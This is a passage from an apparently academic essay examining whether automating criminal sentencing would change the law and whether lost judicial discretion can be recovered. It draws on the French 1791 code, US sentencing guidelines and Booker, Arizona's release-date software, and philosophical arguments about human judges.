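Re and Solow-Niederman treat this pressure on the law as a danger. Bagaric and Wolf also expect that a new way of deciding cases may change the underlying law, but they look forward to it. They cite the American move to sentencing guidelines. Until the 1980s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence within the broad range a statute allowed. Congress then created a commission to write guidelines, and the commission studied the records of about 40,000 convictions and discussed what punishment is for. Handing sentencing over to computers would be an even bigger change, so Bagaric and Wolf think there is a reasonable prospect that it would prompt another review.

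The precedent is awkward for them because they also regard sentencing grids as a key cause of mass incarceration in the United States. In their view, the review failed because it paid too little attention to evidence about what punishment achieves and endorsed proportionality only in theory. The history of the guidelines therefore supports the prediction that a new procedure can change the substance of the law, but gives little reason to expect an improvement.

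Bagaric and Wolf want much shorter sentences. Under their proposal, the presumptive sentence for burgling a home would fall from 24–63 months to at most 6 months, and the sentence for first-degree murder would fall from life to 20 years. Congress could make these reductions without any software. Software would also not remove the political obstacle, which is that voters have rewarded politicians for being tough on crime.

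Other parts of the proposal would change the law specifically because a computer would apply it. For example, Bagaric and Wolf would allow a discount of up to 25% for a guilty plea, but the algorithm needs a single figure, so they choose the midpoint, 12.5%. Suppose two armed robbers each face a starting sentence of 24 months. One confesses when the police arrive, and the other pleads guilty on the morning of the trial. A judge could give the first the full discount, reducing the sentence to 18 months, and the second no discount. The program would give both 21 months. A programmer could add a rule about the timing of the plea, but somebody would have to write similar rules for planning, harm to the offender's dependants, and every other factor that comes in degrees.

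Bagaric and Wolf would also make proportionality measurable. Researchers would estimate how much each kind of crime sets back its victims' wellbeing, drawing on work such as the OECD's Better Life Index, and the program would choose a penalty that sets back the offender by a similar amount. This is a clear example of what Re and Solow-Niederman call datafication, but Bagaric and Wolf propose it because they think it would make punishment fairer.

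They distrust judges' discretion partly because of evidence of racial bias. They cite an analysis of more than 77,000 offenders, which found that courts gave black offenders prison terms 12% longer than white offenders with identical crimes and records. Re and Solow-Niederman accept that human judges are often prejudiced, but fear that fixing this with software would take away the public's part in deciding what justice requires. The disagreement is about how much consistency matters compared with mercy and participation, so further research on sentencing could not settle it.

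Fixed sentences can also shift discretion to prosecutors. Bagaric and Wolf report that American prosecutors have threatened defendants with mandatory penalties to make them plead guilty to other charges, which in effect lets the prosecutor choose the sentence. They expect milder penalties to weaken such threats.

Under their proposal, people would still decide guilt, and a judge would settle any disputed facts before the computer set the penalty. Their article therefore supports the half of the fifth premise about rules on punishment, but it contains no evidence that legislatures would redefine the offences.

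### Laws drafted with computers in mind

Denmark has gone furthest toward writing law for machines. Since July 2018, an agreement among all the parties in its parliament has required ministries to assess whether new bills are ready for digital administration. Official guidance recommends simple rules, consistent terms and, where suitable, objective criteria that allow authorities to process cases automatically.

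Rewriting a rule so that software can apply it can change who qualifies. Suppose a benefit is available to parents who are "genuinely single". An official may have to visit the home to find out. If the rule instead depends on whether another adult is registered at the address, a computer can check instantly, but a single mother whose brother has moved in loses the money.

The Danish requirement mainly affects administrative law, and the guidance leaves room for discretion where a case calls for it. The requirement does not appear to have changed any criminal offence. Theft in Denmark still requires the purpose of obtaining an unjustified gain, which would be about as hard to automate as dishonesty.

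*Cracking the Code* (2020), an OECD working paper on rules as code, proposes that lawyers, policy staff and programmers write a rule's text and code together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, can't change any country's criminal law, and the proposal doesn't seem to have led a member state to alter an offence. An experiment in New South Wales came fairly close to criminal law. In 2020 the state released its community gaming regulation, which tells charities and clubs what raffles and similar games they may run, as both text and code. Breaking such rules can be an offence, so the code helps people find out what counts as a crime, but it doesn't seem to have changed what a prosecutor has to prove.

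The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to help draft laws and suggest amendments. The government planned to connect its laws with court judgments and data from public services, and expected to legislate up to 70% faster. There is no public evidence that the use of AI has altered a criminal offence, but outsiders would struggle to tell because a statute doesn't show who or what suggested its wording.

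Even if the Emirati system did write a new offence, that alone wouldn't confirm that the law is being rewritten to suit the software. Either an AI or a human could draft an offence full of moral terms or one that a computer could apply. The critics need a case in which lawmakers changed an offence so that software could enforce it.

Governments can automate the offences that already suit a computer and leave theft and murder alone. This is easier than rewriting the law to suit the software, which may be why they have not done so. As long as there are plenty of ticketing and licensing offences to automate, a ministry has little reason to spend years persuading a legislature to redefine dishonesty.

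Software that must itself obey the law is a newer source of pressure to rewrite it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that the law must take a form that AI agents (programs that act without a person approving each step) can follow. They propose to register every agent, link it to a person who is legally responsible for it, and check its acts against the relevant law as they happen. They focus on responsibility for what agents do and don't set out to redefine crimes. But such checks would be easier to run on a numerical limit than on a word like "dishonestly", so a legislature that adopted the proposal might come to prefer numerical limits.

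### The breathalyser

Legislators were creating offences without fault elements long before computers existed. In 1846 an English court held a tobacco dealer liable for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he didn't know anyone had tampered with it. Victorian food and factory laws often worked the same way. Strict liability has attracted governments ever since, because prosecutors can bring and win more cases when they don't have to prove what a manufacturer knew.

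Drink-driving law in Britain is a closer match to the murder example, because a measuring technique helped to change the definition of a crime. It was already an offence to drive while unfit through drink, and a court had to judge whether a driver was unfit from evidence such as a doctor's examination. The *Road Safety Act 1967* added the offence of driving with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. The police could screen drivers with a breathalyser and send a sample to a laboratory. The prosecution no longer had to prove that the alcohol had affected anyone's driving, so a driver with a reading of 85 was guilty of the new offence even if they drove perfectly. The new offence did not cover a driver who swerved across the road with a reading of 75.

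Parliament kept the old offence, so the police could still prosecute the second driver. The example therefore counts against the idea that a measurable test must drive out human judgment. But prosecutors now use the newer offence far more often, which shows that a new definition can replace the old one in most cases without a repeal, a change that critics would miss if they looked only for deleted words.

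Whether someone is fit to drive is less of a moral question than whether they have a malignant heart, and most people would probably say the 1967 Act improved the law. Ministers and MPs also chose the limit themselves, and a later parliament can lower it. If software led to similar changes in other offences, people would still control how those crimes are defined, but courts would have less say over who deserved a conviction.

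### Fair notice and arbitrary power

Vague moral language can give officials too much power. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's vagrancy law that applied to "rogues and vagabonds" and people who wandered without a lawful purpose. People couldn't tell what the law prohibited, and the police could arrest almost anyone they disliked. A measurable rule would have given people fair notice and limited the police, whether or not a computer applied it.

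Moral elements also do less good if courts don't take them seriously. Many American states treat an intentional killing as first-degree murder if the killer premeditated and deliberated. Mannheimer (2011) describes the complaint that courts fail to apply this test coherently. Many courts hold that a killer can premeditate in the instant before the killing, which leaves almost nothing to separate first-degree from second-degree murder. Replacing a test like this with a clearer one would remove less human judgment than the statute's wording suggests.

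But making an offence clear is different from making it easy for a computer to apply. The table compares the current word in the law of theft with two possible replacements, assuming the other elements of the offence are met.

| Person who takes the bicycle | "Dishonestly" | "Knowing that the owner hasn't agreed" | "When it isn't registered in the taker's name" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks someone dumped it | Not guilty, if the court believes him | Not guilty, if the court believes him | Guilty |
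| She keeps it because the owner owes her £300, knowing that she has no right to | Depends on the standards of ordinary decent people | Guilty | Guilty |
| He falsifies the register before taking it | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |

The second version gives people clearer notice than "dishonestly" does and still protects the man who made an honest mistake, but under it nobody can ask whether ordinary decent people would condemn the woman who was owed money. The third version is the easiest to automate and has the worst results. A legislature that only wanted clear law would have no reason to choose the third version over the second, so choosing it would be fairly good evidence that the legislature was accommodating the software.

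### How to separate software from older pressures

Official documents are the easiest evidence to collect. If the notes to a bill give automatic processing as the reason for removing a fault element, that is direct evidence for the critics' argument. Denmark is a good place to look because ministries there have to consider digital administration when they prepare a bill. Officials may leave out their real reasons, though, so a search that found nothing wouldn't prove much.

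Timing alone is poor evidence that a rule was changed to suit a technology, as football shows. Jotwell's reviewer applies Re and Solow-Niederman's ideas to the sport's use of video review. Video review generally settles factual questions, such as whether the ball crossed the line, but only advises the referee on penalties and sendings-off. In 2019, a year after it entered the laws of the game, football's rule-makers made it an offence to score with the hand even by accident. The technology may have prompted this move to strict liability, but people also disliked seeing goals scored by hand, and the rule-makers might have banned them anyway.

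Comparing places would help more. Suppose ten American states let software decide minor theft cases and ten don't, and that over the next decade six of the first group and four of the second remove the intent requirement from the offence. If the groups were otherwise alike, older pressures would explain about four of the six changes and software the other two. With so few states, a difference of two could easily be chance. The states that adopted the software might also have preferred simple offences from the start, so a researcher would need to check how both groups had been writing their offences beforehand.

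The elements a legislature removes would also help show why it rewrote the law. A government that only wants cheaper prosecutions would likely remove elements that are expensive to prove, such as what a manufacturer knew. Software creates pressure to remove anything it can't measure, including things a witness can easily establish. A police officer can describe disorderly behaviour in two sentences, so if a legislature replaced "disorderly" with a noise limit of 85 decibels, it would more likely be to allow the use of a sensor than to save the prosecution trouble.

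Language models provide a further test because they can work with words that older software couldn't handle. If the limits of software were driving legislatures to remove moral elements, legislatures should remove fewer as courts switch to language models. If they keep removing them at the same rate, the cause is more likely to be the cost of trials or the wish for more convictions.

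## Whether lost discretion can be recovered

If a legislature removed dishonesty from the law of theft and later regretted it, it could put the word back with a one-line amendment. The sixth premise of the slippery slope argument is that the amendment wouldn't be enough, because by then the courts would lack the staff, skill or money to judge dishonesty again. Both routes to losing control depend on this premise.

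No country has left criminal judgment to software long enough to test the premise directly. But legislatures have taken discretion away from judges through written rules alone, and judges later regained some of it.

### France's fixed penalties

Judges in eighteenth-century France had wide freedom over punishment and a bad reputation for how they used it. Department of Justice Canada's *The French Revolution and the organization of justice* describes severe sentences for ordinary people and extremely lenient ones for the privileged. In 1764 the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria proposed that judges should only complete a syllogism from the law and the accused person's act. The Penal Code of 1791, which *Des peines en général in the French Code pénal of 1791* (Wiązek, 2023) calls the first French criminal codification, came close to this. It set an exact penalty for each serious crime and left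 the judge to announce it.

The code worked a little like a program. Theft by breaking in carried eight years of hard labour in chains, and each of several listed circumstances added two years. A burglar who worked at night, with an accomplice and a weapon, got 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14 years. The code had special rules for offenders under 16 and for the elderly, but the judge couldn't reduce an adult burglar's sentence on the grounds that he had been hungry. The code also abolished pardons for crimes that went before a jury.

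But the verdict still belonged to the jury of twelve that the revolutionaries had introduced, and three votes were enough to acquit. A juror who thought the burglar deserved four years had to choose between fourteen and none, so acquittal was closer to the sentence they thought fair. Juries acquitted many people who had plainly done what the prosecution said, often by finding that they had acted without criminal intent. Judges had lost their discretion over sentences, and jurors were making up for it by acquitting, the only way they could.

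The Penal Code of 1810 replaced many of the fixed penalties with ranges. For example, judges could now set a limited term of forced labour at anywhere from 5 to 20 years. The acquittals were one reason for the change, but they can't be the only one, because Napoleon's drafters also wanted harsher punishment. Their code brought back branding and life sentences, which the 1791 code had abolished.

The judges also recovered only part of their discretion. The death penalty and life sentences had no range, so juries kept acquitting defendants to spare them these punishments. In 1824 a new law let judges reduce the penalty for a few serious crimes if they found extenuating circumstances. In 1832, 41 years after the first code, another law let juries find such circumstances in any serious crime, which obliged the court to impose a lower penalty.

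France is evidence against the sixth premise, but it had the advantage of juries, which automatic penalties would lack. Jurors came to each trial from outside the system, so they hadn't got used to fixed penalties, and a government that couldn't get convictions had a strong reason to give way. An online conviction for travelling without a ticket, for example, would never go before a jury.

### The federal sentencing table

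The US Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 because federal judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, describes the resulting guidelines as algorithms that committees made without computer code. One early draft required users to take the fourth root of the value of damaged property. The final version, which took effect in November 1987, was simpler but still turned much of sentencing into arithmetic.

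Suppose a woman hands a bank teller a note threatening to shoot him, leaves with $4,000 and later pleads guilty. Robbery starts at level 20. The court adds two levels because the money belonged to a bank and two for the death threat, and subtracts three because she accepted responsibility:

20 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 21.

The court scores her record separately. A previous sentence of more than 13 months adds three points, and one of at least 60 days adds two. If she has one of each, her five points put her in category III. The court then finds the range, in months, in a table, part of which is shown below.

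| Offence level | Category I (0–1 points) | Category III (4–6 points) | Category VI (13 or more points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 37–46 | 46–57 | 77–96 |
| 24 | 51–63 | 63–78 | 100–125 |

Her range is 46 to 57 months. Congress had required that the maximum of a range generally be no more than 25% above the minimum. A judge could go outside the range only in limited circumstances, such as when the case had an unusual feature that the guidelines didn't adequately cover, or when the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the offender had helped convict someone else.

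Suppose the judge decides at the sentencing hearing that she probably had a gun. Five levels for the gun replace the two for the threat, so she moves to level 24 and a range of 63 to 78 months. The bottom of her range has risen by 17 months because of something she never admitted and no jury found.

The sentencing guidelines were binding until *United States v. Booker* (2005), when the Supreme Court made them advisory. A jury had found that Freddie Booker possessed at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, which with his record meant 210 to 262 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that he had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge gave him 30 years. The Supreme Court held that binding ranges based on such findings violated the right to a jury trial.

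Many judges had resented the guidelines from the start. Donohue reports that J. Lawrence Irving, a federal judge in San Diego, resigned in protest, and that others complained they had become mere "accountants". The court gave judges back their discretion in *Booker* as a side effect of protecting juries, not because it thought judges should have it. It had upheld the guidelines against a different challenge in 1989. The *Booker* remedy passed by one vote, and the four justices who dissented from it would have kept the ranges binding and had juries find the extra facts.

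Judges have not regained discretion where the same principle was applied without that remedy. Many American statutes set a mandatory minimum sentence if the offender did something specific, such as brandishing a gun. In *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find that fact too. Once it does, the judge still has to impose at least the minimum.

### Sentences after *Booker*

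Judges imposed roughly 70% of federal sentences within the guideline range in the last years before *Booker*, and about 62% in 2006. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, the share was 48.6% in fiscal year 2016, reached a low of 41.9% in fiscal year 2022, and rose to 51.5% in fiscal year 2025.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026) puts the share at 59.1% for October 2025 to March 2026, based on preliminary figures. This may overstate any return to the table, because the Commission has changed how it counts cases from a programme that rewards quick guilty pleas. Without the cases from this programme that ended within the range, the share is 54.1%, which is closer to how the Commission used to count.

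Immigration cases also distort the trend, because judges usually sentence them within the range and their share of all cases rose from about 38% in 2025 to 41% in the latest six months. Without them, the share of sentences within the range rose from about 40% to 43%. The new way of counting may account for part of even this small rise.

Judges who sentence outside the range don't always disagree with it. In 2025 the prosecution asked for or agreed to a lower sentence in about 25% of all cases. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in 18.6%, and above the range in almost 5%. Judges therefore use their freedom often, but less often than the headline figure suggests. Their use of it also varies between districts. In the Western District of Texas, 76.4% of sentences were within the range, compared with 11.8% in the Northern District of California, though these courts hear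 very different cases.

The guidelines still influence judges who depart from them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes them as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. A judge must calculate the bank robber's range of 46 to 57 months before considering anything else, so the range could pull her sentence toward it, as the dice did in the German experiment.

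The legal economist Crystal Yang, whose research Donohue cites, found that differences between judges grew after *Booker*. This shows that judges recovered some real freedom, because the differences would hardly have grown if they had all kept following the table. Defenders of the guidelines would call the growth a drawback, and it is one if similar offenders get different sentences for no good reason.

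Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* were less attached to the guidelines than colleagues who had worked when the ranges were binding. Even after a ruling ends the legal duty to follow the ranges, judges may keep the habit until they retire, and federal judges serve for life. In November 2025, twenty years after *Booker*, the Sentencing Commission removed its list of grounds for departing from the range. According to the National Law Review, judges had increasingly stopped using that list and relied on their general discretion instead.

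### Arizona's release dates

When *Booker* made the guidelines advisory, any federal judge could read the ruling and apply it to the next case. If a program applies the law, somebody also has to change the program when the law changes. Arizona's prisons had this problem after the state passed Senate Bill 1310 in 2019.

Most prisoners there who can earn time off get one day of credit for every six days they serve. The new law raised this to three days for every seven for people in prison for certain drug possession offences. They qualify if they complete a treatment, education or similar programme and have no previous conviction for a violent or aggravated felony. Someone with a 36-month sentence now leaves after x months, where

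x + (3/7)x = 36,

so x is 25.2. At the old rate it would be about 30.9, so the law brings release forward by nearly six months.

In late 2019 the prison department introduced the Arizona Correctional Information System (ACIS) software. In February 2021 whistleblowers told KJZZ, a Phoenix radio station, that ACIS couldn't apply the new law. Whistleblower Network News' *Hundreds of Arizona Inmates Imprisoned Past Their Release Dates* reports them saying that it could neither identify who qualified for the programmes nor calculate new release dates. Gizmodo's *Software Bug Keeps Arizona Prisoners Behind Bars* reports that the department didn't deny the problem and that staff were trying to do the calculations by hand.

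The department's spokesman said 733 prisoners were eligible for the new scheme but not enrolled, according to StateScoop's *Report software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars*. This figure doesn't measure how many stayed in prison too long, because prisoners had no right to leave early until they had finished a programme. The whistleblowers claimed that "hundreds" were past their release dates, but no official count seems to have confirmed this.

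The software also wasn't the only cause of delay. Fronteras Desk's *Formerly Incarcerated People Say Arizona's Early Release Bill Had Unintended Consequences* cites a letter from the department's director about 98 prisoners who were otherwise eligible for release in June 2019, months before ACIS came into use, but hadn't completed the required programmes.

Officials made legal mistakes too, according to LatinoJustice's *Lawsuit Filed Against AZ Department of Corrections After Misinterpretation of New Law* (2021). The civil rights group sued on behalf of Carlos Hernandez after the department refused him the credits. LatinoJustice (2022) announced that he had left prison in January 2022 under a settlement and that the department had agreed to revise its rule. Fixing the software without correcting the rule wouldn't have helped him.

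The software now seems to work. The Arizona Auditor General's *Annual Compliance Review of Specific Statutory and Policy Requirements* (2025) checked a sample of 31 releases from late 2024. The automated process had identified all nine prisoners who qualified under the 2019 law and calculated their dates correctly. But nine is a small sample. Even if the software got one case in four wrong, it would get nine in a row right about 7.5% of the time.

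People also made mistakes. In two earlier reviews, the auditors found that staff had misapplied an eligibility rule and released prisoners late, one of 123 in one review and one of 80 in the other. Staff also failed to enter records of college-level courses for about 18 months. The software can't credit unrecorded courses, so this increased the risk that someone who had earned early release wouldn't get it.

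Arizona's legislature therefore did get the result it wanted, but years after it had changed the law. The episode supports a weaker form of the sixth premise, in which people recover control late and the delay harms someone else. One whistleblower said that staff who warned against launching ACIS were told "we can't go back now" because the department had already spent too much. ACIS had cost more than $24 million by 2019. A system's cost can make officials unwilling to abandon it even when they know it has failed.

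### Whether people forget how to judge

While ACIS couldn't calculate the new dates, the department depended on staff who could. If people lose a skill once software takes over the work, this fallback would eventually disappear.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. A few months after they began, they found one in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

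Some skills fade more slowly than others without practice. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Sentencing is closer to these mental tasks than to flying by hand.

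Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that stopped using a program for managing its clients' fixed assets. Its accountants found that they no longer understood work they had supposedly been supervising for years. They were able to relearn it, which suggests that such a loss is hard to reverse but not permanent, at least while textbooks and experienced colleagues elsewhere can help.

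There seems to be no similar study of judges. The closest evidence points the other way, since Kentucky's bail judges drifted back to their old practices within a few years of getting advisory software. They could do this because they had formed those practices before the software arrived. A magistrate who has seen a recommended fine in every case since her first day has never developed practices of her own to return to.

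A loss of skill would also be harder to detect in judges than in doctors. Another doctor may find a growth that the first one missed, but when five judges disagree about a burglar's sentence, no test shows which of them has lost the ability to judge. A court would have to look for indirect signs, such as judges who can't explain a sentence without mentioning the software's recommendation, or who miss facts in the file that the software left out.

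### What software would change

*Booker* would be little help against software that only recommends sentences. The Supreme Court made the sentencing ranges advisory, but software recommendations are already advisory, so there is no legal duty to follow them that a court could strike down. If judges follow them out of habit or fear of blame, they could only recover their independence by changing how they work. Courts can do more about automatic penalties, because these need legal authority that a judge can examine. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped issuing unreviewed fraud findings four months after claimants sued.

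Software makes it less likely that someone with power will notice an injustice. A French juror looked at the burglar before deciding whether he should spend fourteen years in irons, and an American judge had to face the person she was giving a sentence she thought was wrong. Both had a reason to resist and the power to act. If a program convicts a passenger overnight, no official has to face her. Prisoners in Arizona had even less chance of spotting the mistake, since many would not have known how to work out their correct release date. The public found out because staff talked to a journalist.

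But software can make mistakes easier to correct once somebody suspects them. Michigan's agency could review more than 60,000 fraud findings, whereas nobody could search French jury verdicts for acquittals that were really protests against the penalty. This advantage depends on someone having a duty to check. Arizona already required a yearly check of release dates, and in 2025 its legislature gave that job to a new independent office.

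The loss of staff and skill matters less for minor offences than critics tend to assume. Suppose England automated every case in the Single Justice Procedure and later wanted magistrates to take them all back. At 3.6 minutes each, the 780,383 prosecutions of 2024 would take about 7,800 six-hour days. Magistrates sit for at least 13 days a year, so 600 of them could do the work. Spending 15 minutes on each case would be a great improvement and would require about 2,500 magistrates. They would also need legal advisers. But magistrates are volunteers who need no law degree, and the government recruited almost 1,500 in the first half of 2026, so a determined government could probably rebuild this capacity in a few years.

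Discretion would be harder to recover for serious crime. It takes decades to train a judge who can sentence a murderer, partly because she first has to watch other people do it. If a country let software set these sentences for a generation, it might have the money and the legal power to return to human judges but nobody who had ever sentenced anyone. France and the United States never faced this problem because their judges kept hearing cases, and American state courts kept sentencing offenders under many different systems.

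Discretion is easiest to recover before anyone depends on the software, as when Scotland's judges let their sentencing database lapse. Once people do depend on it, a country could keep its judges and magistrates in practice by sending them a random share of cases without any recommendation. For the Single Justice Procedure, 2% of cases at 15 minutes each would take about 650 sitting days a year, which is the combined minimum for 50 magistrates.

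## Whether punishment requires a human decision-maker

The seventh premise of the slippery slope argument is that a country would be wrong to use sentencing software even if its judges kept their skills, the country could switch the software off at any time, and the software chose the same punishment as a good judge. No experiment can settle whether that is true, but some versions of the premise rest on claims about what software can do, which experiments can test. Other versions would apply even if the software were perfect.

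### Blame from a fellow citizen

A £400 fine and a £400 tax bill cost the same, but only the fine is a judgment that the person did wrong. The philosopher Antony Duff built a theory of punishment on this difference. In his account, a trial calls a citizen to answer to the rest of the community for what he did, and punishment expresses their blame and gives him a way to make amends. Those who blame him also need the standing to do so. A thief, for example, is poorly placed to blame another thief for dishonesty, and Duff thinks a state has less standing to blame an offender it has treated as an outsider.

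Critics of automated punishment can extend this theory to software, arguing that a program isn't a member of the community and can't be a victim of theft. If a program fines the man from the library £400, he loses the money but nobody has blamed him, so the fine is more like a tax than a punishment.

Defenders can reply that the blame comes from the community and the program only passes it on. This seems right for speeding, because Parliament has condemned driving above the limit and the camera establishes that the driver did it. This reply works less well for theft, because if no person has considered whether the accused was dishonest, nobody holds the opinion that the fine is supposed to express.

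Duff's theory supports having a person who endorses the blame, but that person need not work out the fine. A magistrate could meet this requirement by reading the file and adopting the software's sentence as her own. The theory doesn't vindicate every human court, though, since a magistrate who spends 3.6 minutes on a case may not form much of an opinion about it.

### A judge who could be the defendant

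Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be tried by jurors like herself, which gives her a reason to take care and makes her verdict part of how citizens govern themselves. They count this among the best reasons for keeping jury trials, and suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it also has robot defendants.

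Judges and defendants rarely swap places. A magistrate with a house and a pension is unlikely to steal a coat to keep warm. But someone could accuse her of a crime, and she would then face the same law and courts as the people she judges, whereas a program can't go to prison.

*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) rejects this argument, though it opposes AI judges on other grounds. The paper argues that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that a court with AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from being careless with people unlike themselves, officials could check whether the program gives poor defendants longer sentences than rich ones for the same crime. That check might protect poor defendants better than relying on a magistrate to imagine being in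 their place.

Such a check would not satisfy someone who thinks that free people should answer only to their equals. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe there is a reason to keep human judgment in some areas even if machines produce better results in every practical respect. Evidence about results can't refute this principle, but the principle also sets no limit on how much worse the results could get before we should abandon it.

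### Mercy and doubt

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Mercy in the strict sense means choosing to demand less than one rightfully could. Suppose a programmer makes the software take 25% off the sentence of any burglar who is dying, so that 24 months becomes 18. The rule is humane, but it entitles every dying burglar to the reduction, so applying it is not mercy in this sense.

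The burglar may not care about this distinction, since he leaves prison on the same day either way. Judges also show mercy unevenly, because a burglar who can make a judge feel sorry for him will do better than one who can't. And a current language model could recommend leniency in a case that no rule-writer had foreseen, but it can't see that it might have ended up in the burglar's position. The argument from mercy therefore depends heavily on the argument from role reversal, and someone who rejects one has little reason to accept the other.

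Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, argued in May 2026 that a program measures how much doubt there is, while jurors also have to consider what kind of doubt it is. She was discussing the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge will execute a man unless he can lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%.

In a version of an old puzzle about evidence, 98 of the 100 passengers in a carriage have no ticket, and the only evidence against one woman is that she was in the carriage. She is 98% likely to be guilty, which would be enough for the court in the film. But a jury shouldn't convict her, because nothing in the evidence is about her in particular. However, a programmer could make the software require evidence about the individual, so an automated system could also decline to convict her.

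A program still wouldn't dread making a mistake. Chakravarti cites the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the reasonable doubt rule to medieval Christians who were afraid to take on a task they thought belonged to God. She thinks jurors' willingness to bear this burden is part of what makes a conviction legitimate. But Whitman also suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gives jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people share the responsibility. Courts have evidently long tried to ease the burden. A judge who signs a program's recommendation also gets moral comfort, with much less effort, so this argument also counts against some software that leaves the decision to a human.

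### Someone to answer for the sentence

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that a responsible person must express the reasons for a legal decision. He imagines a camera that fines a driver for running a red light and takes the money from her bank account, with no appeal. No official's prejudice can affect the fine, but responsibility for it has moved to whoever wrote the code. Pasquale writes mainly about civil law and has no objection to a chatbot issuing fishing licences.

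Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a more exact account of what it takes for people to remain responsible. They developed it for weapons that choose their own targets, but meant it to apply more widely. They don't think it is enough to have a person "in the loop", since that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. Instead they set two conditions:

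- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human who helped to design or operate it.

Michigan's unemployment software failed the tracking condition because it could make the same finding of fraud for an employer's clerical error as for a deliberate lie. A speed camera comes closer to meeting both the tracking and tracing conditions. Police chiefs set the threshold and can answer for it, and a driver who was rushing someone to hospital can take her case to court.

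Neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control requires a human to decide every case. They rely on a philosophical tradition in which people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, so a person who hands a decision to a machine can still be responsible for it. Their account therefore supports putting a named person in charge of the system more clearly than it supports requiring a human judge.

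Having a named person responsible for an automated system may be enough for a £66 ticket fine, but less so for prison. Suppose a program sentences 100,000 people and gets one sentence in a thousand badly wrong. The official in charge can explain why she accepted that error rate, but she can't tell one of the 100 people serving a wrong sentence why he got four years unless somebody examines his case.

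### Volokh's blind competition

In *Chief Justice Robots*, a draft from January 2019, Volokh argues that we should evaluate an automated judge by its results, whereas the arguments above all concern who does the judging. He thinks we should use a program that writes sound judgments, just as we should use one that diagnoses illness reliably, whether or not we call either intelligent. The program would have to give reasons, because he expects that people wouldn't trust decisions without them.

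Volokh proposes a competition named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. In a competition for judges, a program and ten average judges might decide the same ten cases, and ten experts would grade the opinions without knowing who wrote them. On questions of law, the experts would grade each opinion by how much it persuaded them, but Volokh would test findings of fact differently. The program would be good enough if it did at least as well as the average judge. It wouldn't need to match the best judges, because the courts can't fill every post with them.

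Volokh would begin with software that drafts opinions for judges. If judges kept adopting the drafts, he would let the software decide cases, which would also stop prejudiced judges from interfering with its decisions. Volokh has catalogued how slippery slopes work, and here he recommends that courts go down one deliberately, testing the software along the way. He accepts that the United States would probably need constitutional changes first. His main practical worry is that people would hack the program or exploit its glitches.

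The competition can't answer Duff's argument or the one from role reversal, because both depend on who wrote the opinion, and the experts aren't told that. Volokh's best response is that human judging has victims too. A cheaper, quicker and less prejudiced program would help people who can't afford a long case, and they might reasonably care more about those benefits than about who wrote the opinion.

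Persuasion is also a poor test of whether a sentence is the right length. Suppose a judge gives a burglar 18 months, the program gives him 24, and the reasons for both sentences are well argued. Experts who favour long sentences will probably find the program's reasons more persuasive. If most experienced lawyers have got used to sentences that are too long, a program could win the competition by imposing them.

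### When an algorithm performs well enough

Ryberg, who argued against Chiao that consistent sentences can be consistently wrong, has also examined when an algorithm would sentence well enough to replace a judge. Requiring it to give the same sentences as judges is a flawed test, because an algorithm could fail by avoiding a judge's bias. Suppose a judge gives a man eight months but would have given him six without a certain bias. An algorithm that gives him six months would fail the test.

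Ryberg prefers to ask whose sentences are better according to the best ethical theory of punishment. But philosophers don't agree on the best theory, and most theories are vague about how many months a burglar deserves. In Thomsen's example, three theories recommend 30, 180 and 135 days. If a judge gives 150 days and an algorithm gives 100, the algorithm is closer to the first recommendation and the judge is closer to the other two, so we can't say whose sentence is better without first choosing a theory.

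| Deserved sentence | Judge's error | Algorithm's error | Who is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 days | 70 days | Algorithm |
| 180 days | 30 days | 80 days | Judge |
| 135 days | 15 days | 35 days | Judge |

Nobody can say which did better without choosing between the theories. Keeping a human in charge doesn't avoid this problem. If a recommendation persuades the judge to change 150 days to 100, we still have to choose a theory to know whether the advice helped. Risk scores raise a similar problem, because the more accurate of two tools may still be worse if it makes more of the errors that matter most. Comparing them requires weighing the harm of a new crime against the harm of needless months in prison.

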